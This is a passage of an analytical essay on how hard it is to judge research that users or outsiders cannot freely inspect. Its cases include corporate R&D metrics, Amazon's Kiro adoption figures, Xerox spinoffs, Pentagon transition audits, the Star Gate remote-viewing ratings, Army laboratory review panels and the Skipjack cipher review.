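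These are managers' accounts of their own practice in ten organizations, so they do not show that the practice works. But there are good reasons not to let customers choose tier 1 research. Its benefits may take 8 to 15 years to appear, while tier 3's customers often look only three to five years ahead. By the time the benefits arrive, the researchers may have left and nobody may connect the product with their work. And if an idea could help several business units, each would rather another paid for it.

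Measures based on market results can distort the choice of early research even if no customer is involved. Hauser and Katz discuss an "R&D effectiveness index", which multiplies the share of revenue from new products by the sum of profit and research spending, then divides by research spending. Suppose new products bring in 40 percent of a company's revenue, profit is 10 percent of revenue and research costs 8 percent. The index is 0.4 × 18 / 8, or 0.9. If the company cancels all its exploratory work, research spending might fall to 5 percent and profit rise to 13 percent. The new products now on sale came from earlier research, so their share of revenue stays at 40 percent and the index rises to 1.44, while the damage will appear years later, perhaps under another manager.

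Hauser's 1998 study showed that a company using only this index could wrongly reject or select a significant fraction of its projects. The remedy was to reward researchers less for the index and more for measures that expose them to less risk. Publications might be one such measure, if the same work leads to both good papers and profitable ideas. This option is weaker for confidential research, because the company would have to find someone inside to referee the papers.

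Zettelmeyer and Hauser suggest extending the chain of customers backward, so that tier 2 and tier 3 researchers would judge tier 1. These judges would understand the work. However, some interviewees already thought tier 3 researchers were shortsighted, and researchers under pressure to deliver a pilot may see little value in an idea that is many years from use.

### Short-termism and subsidies

A unit manager who turns down long-range research may be acting sensibly. Hauser and Katz point out that managers change jobs and may never get credit for a success that comes years later. A manager's promotion may also depend on two or three projects, while the company can spread its risks over many.

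Suppose a new version of the coating costs $10 million now and will return $30 million to the engine division in five years. The company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, so to the company the return is worth 30/1.1⁵, or about $18.6 million today. The division's manager discounts it at 30 percent, which makes it worth 30/1.3⁵, or about $8.1 million. The company would gain $8.6 million from the project, but the manager would see a loss of $1.9 million and decline. If the company pays at least $1.9 million of the cost, the manager will agree.

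Now suppose the researchers could make a more general coating for the same $10 million. It would return only $20 million to the engine division, but another $25 million to the division that makes turbines for power stations.

| Coating | Value today to the company ($ million) | Value today to the engine manager ($ million) | Smallest subsidy needed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For jet engines only | 18.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
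| For both divisions | 27.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

The general coating is worth $9.3 million more to the company, but the engine manager values it less and needs a larger subsidy. At the same 30 percent rate, the turbine manager would value it at $6.7 million. Together the two managers value it at $12.1 million, so they could fund it without a subsidy. But each would rather wait for the other to pay, and if both wait, nobody develops it. Zettelmeyer and Hauser describe central funding as a way to enforce cooperation in such cases.

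Central funding was common for tier 1 in the organizations visited. One chief executive constantly had to defend it to the business unit managers, and believed the units would spend too little on research without it. A chief technical officer said that units had cut their research budgets to raise short-term profits, but still used the central laboratory because the company paid part of the cost.

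A subsidy makes the customer's decision less informative, though. If the company pays $4.6 million toward the general coating, the engine manager's agreement shows only that the manager thinks it is worth at least $5.4 million. If the company pays everything, agreement shows almost nothing about the coating's value. To choose the right subsidy, the company has to know how heavily the manager discounts the future and how much other divisions will gain, but managers who want a larger subsidy have a reason to sound pessimistic.

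One interviewee argued that units judge tier 1 research better if they don't have to pay for it. This is plausible, since a manager who isn't protecting a budget can consider whether the idea is good. But the main advantage of making units pay is that it discourages managers from endorsing research they don't value. A company could reasonably ask managers both what they think of a project and whether they would help fund it, and look more closely at projects they praise but won't help fund.

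### From adoption to value

A customer's adoption of research shows that the work was valuable only if the customer could see the benefit, would itself suffer any harm the research prevents, was free to refuse the work, and could not have got something as good elsewhere. Research groups like to cite adoption as proof of value, but any of these conditions can fail.

Customers often cannot see what they are getting. Hauser and Katz worked with a credit card company that tolerated no bubbles or blemishes in its plastic, although cardholders never noticed blemishes as long as the magnetic strip worked. A team that made the plastic smoother could have reported that every customer had adopted its improvement, even though none of them cared about smoothness.

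The benefit of preventing rare accidents is especially hard to see. Suppose the engine division runs 500 engines, and the coating halves the rate of serious blade failures from two per thousand engines a year to one. The division would go a year without a failure about 37 percent of the time with the old blades and about 61 percent with the new ones. A first year without a failure is therefore only weak evidence that the coating helped.

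The customer may also pass the harm on to someone else. Hauser and colleagues cite a case in which an internal supplier had an aggressive goal of reducing the defects its customer found. The customer found fewer, but only because it let more through to final assembly, where they required extra rework, and the company lost money. An evaluator would have needed to ask the final assembly group, which had no part in the rating.

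When employees are not entirely free to refuse an internal tool, it may be widely used even though some of them want a rival, as happened with Amazon's coding assistant, Kiro. In November 2025, Amazon told its engineers that Kiro was its recommended tool and that it did not plan to support additional third-party tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). It had already marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use". Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider, says that roughly 70 percent of Amazon's software engineers used Kiro. But about 1,500 employees had endorsed adopting Anthropic's rival tool, Claude Code, in an internal forum.

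Amazon's usage figures also included unnecessary use. The company set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week and ranked employees by how much they used it. Some employees then ran an in-house AI tool on unnecessary tasks to improve their position, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Amazon later shut down a ranking of activity on Kiro, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

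In 2026 Amazon gave its engineers access to Claude Code and Codex after all. Tangermann, in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, quotes the company's claim that 83 percent of them were using Kiro. Amazon gave this figure as it was opening access, so it presumably reflects use under the restrictions more than free choice. Kiro's share a year later, without rankings or targets, would be much better evidence of what engineers prefer. They may well keep using it, since a compulsory tool can also be good.

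Kiro's value to Amazon's engineers also depends on the alternatives. Without Kiro, they could have used Claude Code, so Kiro's value to them is only the difference between the two tools, which is negative for an engineer who prefers Claude Code. Amazon may still have gained, because it sells Kiro and used its engineers' feedback to improve it. The engineers' adoption figures cannot separate Amazon's gain from the benefit to the engineers.

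A division's decision to keep using a coating developed by the company's research lab can be good evidence that the coating is worth the price to that division. This is so if the division pays from its own budget, could have bought a competing product, and measures the coating's failures and bears their cost. The decision doesn't show that the researchers understood why the coating works, or that other divisions benefited.

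### Research that Xerox did not use

Research can also be valuable even if its own company did not want it. The best-known example is Xerox, which made its fortune from copiers. According to Chesbrough's *Graceful exits and missed opportunities*, 35 technology-based organizations emerged from Xerox's research centers between 1979 and 1998. One was Adobe, which two former Xerox researchers founded in 1982.

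Chesbrough shows that Xerox deliberately managed many of its inventions' departures into new companies, rather than carelessly "fumbling the future" as people often say. It mostly left these companies alone at first, later set up an internal venture capital operation, and eventually kept only the companies that fitted its corporate strategy. Some of the others found outside investors and prospered, so Xerox gave up much of the value of its own research.

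Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* that a successful business model helps managers see how to make money from a technology, but also limits their search for other ways to profit from later technologies. Xerox's managers could therefore have been right that an invention would do little for the copier business and still have underestimated its value.

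Xerox's mistake looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, because people remember the companies that succeeded. Xerox might have failed with the same technologies if it had kept them. But researchers took the neglected work to other investors and customers, who judged it again. If Xerox had kept all of it as trade secrets, the only people to judge it would have been its own managers, who showed little interest.

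## How military and intelligence users rate classified research

Unlike the researchers who left Xerox, researchers at a weapons laboratory usually cannot take neglected work elsewhere. They depend on the opinion of a few military offices, which seldom share a manager or a budget with the laboratory. The drone coating might go first to an Army engineering center, then to the office that buys the drone, and only years later to the crew that flies it. Officials use the term "technology transition" for the move of a result from a laboratory into a funded program or operational use.

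### Surveys, agreements and counts

Brown (1996), in *Applying the Principles of the Government Performance and Results Act*, describes an early attempt to measure research performance at the US Army Research Laboratory, which the Army had formed from seven older organizations. The laboratory was a pilot project under a 1993 law that required federal agencies to set goals and measure their progress. It was the only research organization among the pilots (Brown, *Measuring performance at the army research laboratory*). The laboratory surveyed its customers, collected numerical measures of its work and had outside scientists review its technical quality.

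The people who fill in customer surveys rarely use the equipment themselves. The National Research Council lists the soldier in the field among the laboratory's major stakeholders, but program managers, acquisition executives and the Army's training command speak for the soldier. Senior Army managers are also stakeholders, and they care mainly about how well the laboratory supports the rest of the Army. A program manager can say whether a coating met its specification, but knows only secondhand whether it helped anyone in combat.

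Missing answers also distort a survey. Suppose the laboratory delivers one result to each of 60 offices, and the 40 that return the form give an average rating of 4.5 out of 5. If the other 20 would have given an average of 2.5, the true average is about 3.8. Secrecy makes this harder to correct, because a result inside a compartment may have only one customer, so nobody else can rate it.

A user who signs a technology transition agreement gives more than an opinion. The laboratory might promise a coating that lasts 1,000 hours at 1,200 °C by a certain date, and the drone office might promise to budget for it if it passes. Many program officials considered such agreements a key way to hold both sides to their word, according to *Defense Technology Development*, a 2013 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. Because the two sides sign before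 they know the result, neither can easily change the standard afterward. Still, an agreement is only evidence that somebody wanted the coating when they signed, and the drone office may later get a new manager or lose its budget.

The third method is to count the results that users take over. In a typical example, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reports that 21 of 24 demonstration projects, or 88 percent, passed at least some technologies to users. If each project had developed five technologies and each successful project had passed on only one, users would have taken 21 of 120 technologies, or 18 percent. Both percentages would be correct, but a laboratory director would prefer to report the higher one.

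### What happens after the handover

GAO's auditors have repeatedly found that the Pentagon could not say how often transition happened. After examining its small-business research program, they recommended a common definition of transition and a plan to collect better data. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) credits that agency, which funds ambitious military technology, with some success with transition since 2010. But the agency had defined and assessed transition so inconsistently that the auditors could not reliably report a result for its 150 completed programs.

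The same year, the auditors found that the Pentagon was not tracking outcomes in its Rapid Innovation Program either. Nextgov's *Many Projects in Pentagon's Emerging Tech Program Still Stuck in Development* (2015) describes two Navy projects that had not reached users. A filter for interference in military radios needed more money, and a project to improve how torpedo noses work in shallow water needed more tests. Both would be failures in a count of transitions, although neither reason shows that the research was bad. The auditors also complained that nobody had tried to learn why some parts of the military had more success than others.

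In 2013 GAO recommended that every transition program record whether a technology reached its intended user and whether it later benefited an acquisition program or troops in the field. The Pentagon replied that it would continue to measure results "anecdotally" for three, five or even ten years after an investment, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. Anecdotes provide some evidence, but officials have little reason to collect them about technologies that went unused. Tracking was still patchy in February 2025, when GAO reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, did not yet have the goals and measures it needed to judge its newest strategy.

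Intelligence agencies also have difficulty comparing their research with that of their most relevant competitors, which are foreign services. The National Commission for the Review of the Research and Development Programs of the United States Intelligence Community found, in the unclassified version of its report published in 2013, that the agencies made only a limited effort to discover what research their adversaries were doing. An agency that does not know how far a rival has got will struggle to say whether its own laboratory is ahead, even if users rate its work highly.

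### Forty tasks for psychic spies

Few users' ratings of secret intelligence work have become public. An unusually complete set comes from Star Gate, the final name of a US government program that tried to spy by "remote viewing", the supposed psychic ability to describe places one has not visited. The CIA ran such a program from 1972 to 1977, and the Defense Intelligence Agency became directly involved around 1985. May, the physicist who directed much of the research, writes in *Star Gate* that the government spent over $20 million in all. In 1995 Congress asked the CIA to consider taking over the program. The CIA first hired the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit organization, to evaluate it.

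The program had received more than 200 tasks from military organizations since 1986, but began collecting numerical ratings only in 1994. A government reviewer analyzed the ratings of 40 tasks from five organizations in *Summary Report Star Gate Operational Tasking and Evaluation*. Each organization explained its problem to the program manager, who told the viewers as little as possible. The instruction on one tasking sheet was simply "access and describe target". Up to three viewers, all full-time government employees, then worked separately, writing down and sketching whatever came to mind. The organization rated each of their reports for accuracy and value.

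| Score | Accuracy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Major significance |
| 2 | May be true | High value |
| 3 | Possibly true | Of value |
| 4 | Not true | Low value |
| 5 | Possibly not true | No value |
| 6 | Unsure | – |

Scores averaged 3.0 for accuracy and 3.5 for value. Of the 99 accuracy scores, 13 were a 1 and 55 were a 2 or 3. Of the 100 value scores, none was a 1, 11 were a 2, and 80 were a 3 or 4.

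A program manager could have made a decent case from these numbers that many of the psychics' reports were about as useful as an ordinary informant's. More than two-thirds of the reports were rated at least "possibly true". A value score of 3 meant that a report supplemented, confirmed or helped to interpret what analysts already had, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's manual put most reporting from human sources in that category.

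In the interviews, however, no user had ever found a report specific enough to send other intelligence collectors to check it. One organization had asked for help with a suspected spy and gave the viewers more information in each of four successive tasks, including the suspect's name. The viewers never mentioned the large transfers of money that the investigators already knew about and expected to be foremost in the suspect's mind. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995), the report of the American Institutes for Research, concluded that no information from the viewers had ever guided an intelligence operation. The CIA did not take on the program, and the government closed it.

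### How a vague report earns a good score

Part of the trouble was the accuracy scale, in which "may be true" and "possibly true" mean nearly the same thing. The scores were also out of order, since a 5 or a 6 is a better result than a 4 because both leave open that something in the report is right. The reviewer found, however, that reordering the scores hardly changed the averages. A worse problem was that nobody told the users how much of a report had to be correct. One user could give a 1 because a single sentence was correct, while another might expect most of the page to be.

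A draft of the *Summary Report Star Gate Operational Tasking and Evaluation* reproduces a report that received a 1. The target was a prison. The viewer described a crowded site with casually dressed, serious-looking people walking down a narrow ramp, "lots of animals", and low green hills with small structures. The evaluator reasoned that prisoners dress casually and look serious, and accepted the animals because one prisoner had been feeding a cat, but noted that the area did not have many animals. The viewer never mentioned a prison, guards or cells, and the description would fit a summer camp at least as well.

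Long reports make such matches almost inevitable. May gives a rule of thumb from the program's own laboratory that about a third of any response will describe about a third of any site. If a report contains 20 separate statements, each with a one-in-three chance of fitting the target, about seven will fit by luck, and there is an 85 percent chance that at least five will. A user who looks for a handful of matches and ignores the rest will therefore be satisfied most of the time. Adding more statements improves the odds but makes the report less useful, because the user cannot tell which statements are correct.

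May's group had a reasonable remedy for this. For each test, the sponsor listed in advance what mattered about the target, and an analyst who did not know the target coded the viewer's response against the same list. The group then multiplied the share of the target that the viewer had described by the share of the response that was correct. By the rule of thumb, luck gives 0.33 × 0.33, or 11 percent. In a case that May considers one of the best, a viewer described a microwave device in New Mexico and scored 0.80 × 0.69, or 55 percent. One case that the program's director selected from many cannot establish an ability, but padding does lower the score, and the users who rated the 40 tasks had no comparable measure.

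Users also often knew the answer before they read the report. One organization wanted to find out whether viewers could locate a missing person, so it sent staff to various sites and asked the viewers to describe the sites. The person who had visited each site then rated the reports. When the reviewer asked whether someone who had not been there would have rated the reports as accurate, all the raters said no. A real search party would have to use such reports without having been to the site.

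The viewers knew which organization had sent each task. Twenty-six of the 40 tasks came from two task forces against drug trafficking, so a viewer could safely connect almost any target with drugs. The head of analysis at one task force, who thought the reports valuable, had not realized that the viewers knew whom they were working for. Other tasks concerned North Korea at a time when it was constantly in the news. The reviewer examined the 13 top scores for accuracy and found reasons to discount nine of them, including five for targets with heavy press coverage.

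The ratings also varied with the rater's beliefs. The two drug task forces set similar tasks, but one, where the evaluators were mostly skeptics, gave average scores of 2.9 for accuracy and 3.5 for value. The other, where a believer in psychic powers had the final say on every rating, gave 4.1 and 4.0. This is only a correlation between two offices, but it is what one would expect if the reports were too vague to settle what rating they deserved.

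Two sets of evaluators once rated the same three reports, several months apart. The first set gave accuracy scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the second gave 1, 2 and 2, so the viewer who came last the first time came first the second time. Three reports are far too few to measure agreement, but a laboratory that wanted to know whether its users' ratings were reliable would have routinely had reports rated by two separate sets of evaluators.

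Finally, viewers told Mumford and colleagues that they sometimes changed their written reports of what they had "seen" to agree with known facts about the target, and that earlier managers had done so too. Such editing is sensible for an intelligence analyst, but it means an evaluator cannot tell whether a correct statement came from the viewer or from the file.

### The laboratory experiments

The program's laboratory research used a much better test than its users did. A viewer described a randomly selected target photograph. A judge then received the description and five photographs, including the target, and ranked the photographs by how well they matched the description. By chance, the target's average rank would be 3. If *R* is the average rank, the effect size is (3 − *R*)/√2. Vague descriptions do not improve the score, because a statement that fits all five photographs does not help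 the judge choose between them.

The American Institutes for Research asked Jessica Utts, a statistician who had written favorably about psychic research, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist and well-known skeptic, to review this work. They agreed that luck could not explain the results. In *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, Utts reports an average effect size of 0.23 over 445 sessions at SAIC, the contractor that ran the final experiments. That corresponds to an average rank of about 2.67. If the sessions were independent, luck would produce an average rank that low less than once in a million such series.

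Utts concluded that psychic ability was well established by the standards of any other science. She pointed to similar effects in other laboratories, where volunteers tried to pick a target from four possibilities. Across four laboratories, they succeeded in 217 of 650 sessions, or 33 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. She argued that no single flaw was likely to produce such similar results in such different experiments, and that looking for more proof would waste money.

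Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, replied that a departure from chance does not show what caused it. He could not name a flaw that explained the SAIC results, but he thought someone still might. He noted that each generation of psychic researchers had presented experiments as decisive, only for the next generation to quietly drop them as defective. He also disputed that the results from different laboratories were as consistent as Utts believed.

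Both reviewers were troubled that the judge was usually the principal investigator, who knew the viewers well, and both wanted independent judges. This objection is slightly weaker than it looks, because knowing the viewers could improve the ranks only if information about the target had leaked to the judge or the randomization was faulty. A hidden flaw of either kind still seems far more likely than an ability to see the future, and the obvious way to look for one was to have outside researchers repeat the experiment.

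Secrecy had largely prevented outside testing of the program's findings. Hyman observed that until the year or so before he wrote, none of the reports had gone through ordinary peer review, and other laboratories had no chance to replicate the promising findings. After more than twenty years, the program had ten experiments that he considered adequate, all from one laboratory. May points out that a committee of cleared scientists did review the work for several years, but they criticized the experiments rather than repeating them.

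Even if Utts was right, the effect was too weak to be much use. An analyst choosing among four equally likely hiding places would be right 33 percent of the time instead of 25. One SAIC experiment tried to make remote viewing more precise. Viewers tried to detect whether a target had each of five features, so that the pattern could carry a message. Five viewers made eight attempts each and showed no sign of psychic ability. Utts left open whether the government could use remote viewing.

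### Objections from the program's scientists

May argues that the evaluation was rigged. The program had run many hundreds of sessions, but the evaluation covered 40 tasks, all from 1994 or later, when the program was near its end. The evaluators did not interview Joseph McMoneagle, a former viewer who had received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for work on more than 200 missions. The program's staff had sent the CIA about 35 sealed boxes of records. May writes that two of his colleagues gained access to them two years after the evaluation and found all the boxes still sealed.

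The choice of evaluator also looked biased. The CIA had first approached the National Research Council, whose 1988 study had found little or no support for remote viewing. The Council refused because the official in charge thought that study had settled the matter. An internal CIA memo then recommended the American Institutes for Research, whose president, David Goslin, had worked at the Council for seven years. Hyman had chaired the Council's subcommittee on parapsychology. *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology* quotes a 1985 fund-raising letter he had signed for a skeptics' group. The letter asked for help in a "battle against the irrational".

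Some of this criticism is fair. Forty tasks from late in the program cannot show that it had no successes in the 1970s or 1980s, and evaluators should not make claims about the contents of boxes they did not open. Mumford and colleagues acknowledged that they had looked only at recent operations. The complaint about bias is less persuasive, since they gave half of the scientific review to a known supporter and printed her conclusions in full.

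The older successes are poor evidence in any case. McMoneagle estimated that viewers solved 15 to 20 percent of their cases between 1978 and 1984. May calls this close to a miracle because the program received only problems that everyone else had failed to solve. But McMoneagle was assessing his own unit, and his estimate doesn't account for the time investigators lost on the other cases. May also concedes that the program never found a reliable way to tell in advance which reports, or which parts of them, were right. An agency could therefore recognize a success only after it had learned the truth by other means, when it no longer needed the psychic's help.

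### What users can and cannot report

Users can report accuracy only if a statement is specific enough to be wrong and they have an independent way to check it. Even then, they should judge it without knowing which answer is correct. After kidnappers seized the American general James Dozier in Italy in 1981, McMoneagle drew a circular park with a cathedral, and searchers found such a place in Padua, where Dozier was later rescued. When Dozier saw the sketches after his release, he was so impressed that he suggested telling senior officials what to think about if they were kidnapped. But he knew more about the target than anyone else, so he was a poor judge of whether the sketches could have led a stranger to it. The government reviewer recommended mixing in tasks whose answers were already known and having several people rate each report. Combined with decoys like those used in the laboratory,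 these steps would have made the accuracy scores meaningful at little cost.

Perceived value is easier to report because only users can say what they think, but their opinions may have little to do with the work. The investigators of the suspected spy remained very positive after four attempts gave them nothing useful, because they were willing to try anything. Users admitted to "grasping at straws", and the service was free. Only two organizations were at all willing to pay for it, and the management of one would have refused. Enthusiasm for a free service is weak evidence of its value, as it is for fully subsidized research in a company.

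The benefit of research is the hardest thing for a user to report. May imagines a perfect psychic who describes the inside of a hidden Soviet submarine, names the captain's children and says what the crew is having for dinner. The psychic sees water when asked to look outside. All of this is accurate, but it doesn't help the Navy find the submarine. To show that a report had a benefit, a user would have to say what the Navy did differently because of the report and, as with the engine coating, what would have happened without it.

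Users can report their own use of research more reliably than anything else about it, because use happens in their own office and can leave a record. They can say that they put a coating on a drone, bought a second batch or sent a patrol to an address, but they have to write it down. The generous task force put some of the psychics' information into the packages it gave to agents in the field, and kept no record of what the agents did with it. An agent might have acted on a report without telling anybody, so the evaluators' finding that no report ever guided an operation is slightly uncertain. A logbook entry for each package would have removed that doubt, and both the believers and the skeptics in the office could have filled it in.

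## Expert review by cleared outsiders and rival laboratories

A drone crew can report that the coating is on the engine, but not whether the laboratory measured its temperature limit correctly. The laboratory needs other ceramists to check that measurement, but secrecy keeps most of them from seeing the work. It can set up a cleared review board, a panel of experts from outside the research group who receive access to its confidential work to judge it. Or it can ask a second team that already has access, usually at a rival laboratory that does the same kind of work. A board is usually more independent, but a rival team knows the subject better and can spend far longer on the review.

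### A visit from the Army's board

Outside scientists have reviewed the US Army Research Laboratory's work since 1996. The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, organizes the reviews through a board and several panels that report to it. According to the National Academies' *2024 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2025), the board assesses the scientific and technical quality of the laboratory's research over a four-year cycle, a few fields at a time. In 2024 the board covered biology, computing, electronics and materials for extreme conditions.

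The National Academies chose the reviewers, looking for experts in the right fields who had no conflicts of interest. Forty-eight unpaid reviewers took part. Most worked at universities, but one member of the materials panel came from Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory.

A panel that reviewed the drone coating would receive written material in advance and then spend two and a half days with the laboratory's staff. Managers would explain the program as a whole, and the ceramists would present their results and answer questions. Researchers whose projects were not on the agenda could show them on posters. The panel would then discuss the work in private and ask the staff about anything it had not understood. Other experts would read the panel's draft report before publication.

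The laboratory's director asks the panels to do nine things, including comparing the research with work at leading institutions, judging whether its methods are sound, and identifying areas at major risk of missing their objectives. The list explicitly excludes the research's relevance to the Army's mission and its impact on that mission. An older list, in the National Academies' *Assessment at the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, included whether the research reflected an understanding of what the Army required. The director may have had a good reason for the change, since a materials professor probably knows little about drones. But a panel could now give top marks to research that the Army doesn't need.

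The reviewers do not seem to have needed security clearances. They received controlled unclassified information, which the government protects without classifying it, and the board's account of its method mentions nothing more secret. In the National Academies' *Army Research Laboratory Technical Assessment Board*, the task statement for a current panel on weapons sciences provides for the same kind of information. This limit makes it much easier to publish the assessments, which are public, although the panels' private discussions and the comments on the draft stay confidential. But readers can infer little about the laboratory's classified projects from a finding that its materials research is excellent.

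The panels also cannot look at everything, so the board stresses that it assessed only what the laboratory presented. Suppose the laboratory has 40 materials projects, 10 of them weak, and presents 12. If it picks its best 12, the panel will see no weak projects and can honestly praise them all. If the panel instead drew five projects at random from the full list, it would have a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one weak project. The laboratory's briefings were meant to cover a representative sample, and the posters widened that sample, but a random draw would be more convincing and would take almost no extra work.

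### Who picks and pays the reviewers

Other American laboratories arrange such reviews differently. The National Research Council described several of them in 2012, and some details have probably changed since.

| Laboratory | Who picked the reviewers | Length of visit | Who received the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Research Laboratory (2024) | The National Academies | 2.5 days | The Army, then the public |
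| Air Force Research Laboratory | The Air Force's scientific advisory board | A week for each directorate | The Air Force, sometimes the public |
| Naval Research Laboratory | The laboratory itself | 2 to 4 days | The laboratory's managers |
| Sandia, for general science | The University of Texas, with input from Sandia's managers | Several days | Sandia's managers, researchers and board |
| Livermore | The laboratory, subject to its board's approval | – | The Energy Department |

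The Naval Research Laboratory said that the reviewers it had picked were unbiased. They may well have been, but a laboratory that wanted a flattering review would say the same. Sandia, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, put the University of Texas between itself and its reviewers. This helped, although the university also had two seats on the board of the company that ran Sandia. Sandia's researchers had to answer the review panels' criticisms, which makes a review harder to ignore.

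Sandia also had a research advisory board that met twice a year. Unlike the Army's panels, it talked to the laboratory's customers and asked whether earlier investments had led to anything. Sandia reviewed its nuclear weapons work separately, mostly with its own staff.

Whoever picks the reviewers, the organization under review usually pays for the review. The Army Research Laboratory pays for its own assessments under a contract with the National Academies, and it sees the report first. The National Academies' *2022 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024) discloses in a footnote that the text was changed after the sponsor received it, to clarify what one directorate did. The change sounds harmless, and disclosing it is good practice because readers can judge for themselves.

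JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, shows how a sponsor can apply pressure. Many of its studies are classified, and its clients have included the CIA and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, according to FAS's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. In 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which then oversaw JASON, tried to decide who could join. JASON refused and faced closure, Physics World reports, until a nonprofit corporation took over its management. In 2019 the Pentagon canceled JASON's contract without explanation, then offered one lasting eight months. The nuclear weapons agency hired the group that year for three studies, including a classified one on aging plutonium, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. JASON probably survived because it had several clients, whereas a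 board with only one client has more reason to avoid upsetting it.

Since 2025 the National Academies have faced a similar threat on a larger scale. They lost more than 50 federal contracts, cut the staff of their operating arm from 1,200 to 1,000, and reduced the number of boards and committees, according to *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026). President Trump and other Republicans have proposed ending the Academies' federal funding, alleging conflicts of interest on climate panels. The Army's board has continued so far. It plans 12 panels between 2025 and 2028, and the National Academies still list the first three as in progress.

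The Pentagon has also merged the Defense Science Board, which had reviewed its policies for the laboratories, with the Defense Innovation Board (Tucker, *New science and innovation board comes as Pentagon cuts science research elsewhere*). The Air Force's board seems secure for now, since *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) describes a new group of appointments in July. It is too early to tell whether any of this has made reviews worse.

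### Five cryptographers and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and other sensitive communications. It used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking service. Two agents chosen by the government would each hold part of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could still listen in.

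Cryptographers normally trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it. The government would not publish Skipjack, partly because people could then build compatible devices that gave the police no access, and partly because foreign governments might learn the NSA's design techniques. Instead, it promised to let "respected experts from outside the government" study the cipher and report in public. It reportedly invited eleven experts, and six declined.

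According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the other five met from June 21 to 23 at a research center that worked with the NSA. The cipher's designer explained every feature and the reasons for it, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described attempts to break it. The reviewers then worked separately for four weeks, met for three more days in July, and published their report on July 28.

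The panel first considered an attacker who tries every possible key. A Skipjack key has 80 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰ keys, or about a million billion billion. The standard public cipher of the time, DES, had 56-bit keys, so Skipjack had 2²⁴ times as many. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, then after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years, trying every Skipjack key would cost as much as trying every DES key did in 1993. The panel concluded that this attack posed no significant risk for 30 to 40 years.

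It was harder to rule out a shortcut, a flaw in the cipher that lets an attacker find the key with much less work. Brickell designed a set of tests, and Denning ran them at the NSA with help from its programmers. Skipjack's output looked random and had no detectable relation to the key or the original message. The panel also found no weakness in two suspicious keys, one all zeros and one all ones, and no sign of the symmetry that halves the work of searching for a DES key. Denning examined Skipjack's resistance to differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of similar messages and studies how the differences between them spread. The panel concluded that this attack would be no faster than trying every key.

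The panel's five members could not repeat the NSA's years of evaluation in five weeks. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would take "many man-years" and said they had therefore concentrated on reviewing the NSA's own process. Dozens of NSA evaluators had attacked Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The panel's second conclusion, that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack, thus rested largely on work by the agency that had designed the cipher. Its third conclusion was that Skipjack would remain just as strong if an enemy learned how it worked.

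The reviewers were highly qualified, but some were close to the project. Brickell worked at Sandia, which does government work, and David Maher was helping AT&T build the chip into a telephone device. AT&T would have benefited from a favorable verdict, although Maher's work also gave him a better understanding of the chip than most outsiders had.

The interim report covered only the cipher. A user's privacy also depended on the stored keys, the people guarding them and the mechanism that gave the police access, but the panel left these for a final report because parts of the system were unfinished. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts how a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in the access mechanism in 1994. Even if the panel was right about Skipjack, a buyer would have been wrong to treat its finding as a verdict on the whole chip.

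### What cryptographers found once Skipjack was public

The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. According to a list of results in Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, one group posted its first observations the next day. By July 2 it could break a version of the cipher that lacked three of its 320 XOR operations, simple steps that combine bits. The attack took seconds on an ordinary computer. Nobody had proposed using Skipjack without those steps, so the attack did not endanger users, but it suggested that small changes could matter a great deal.

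Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds to learn how large its safety margin is. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005), a longer version of a 1999 paper, describes an attack on 31 rounds. It relies on a difference between two messages that can never turn into a certain other difference after 24 rounds, whatever the key. If a guessed key implies that this has happened, the guess must be wrong. Ruling out keys this way breaks 31 rounds with about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, a quarter of the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key.

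The attack is still far too slow to be practical, and the attacker would also need encryptions of billions of chosen messages. It fails against the full 32-round cipher because each pair of messages then rules out only about 65,000 keys instead of four billion, and checking a pair takes more work than trying those keys one by one.

The panel's verdict held up, especially its third conclusion, because publishing the design did not give these cryptographers a shortcut to breaking the full cipher. But the panel had not reported how narrow the security margin was, and could hardly have done so. It had checked ordinary differential cryptanalysis, which looks for differences that occur unusually often, while Biham and colleagues looked for differences that never occur. Cryptographers had used impossible events before, including against the German Enigma machine in the Second World War, but had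 no general method for applying them to so many rounds. The NSA may have known such a method and chosen 32 rounds accordingly, or it may have been lucky.

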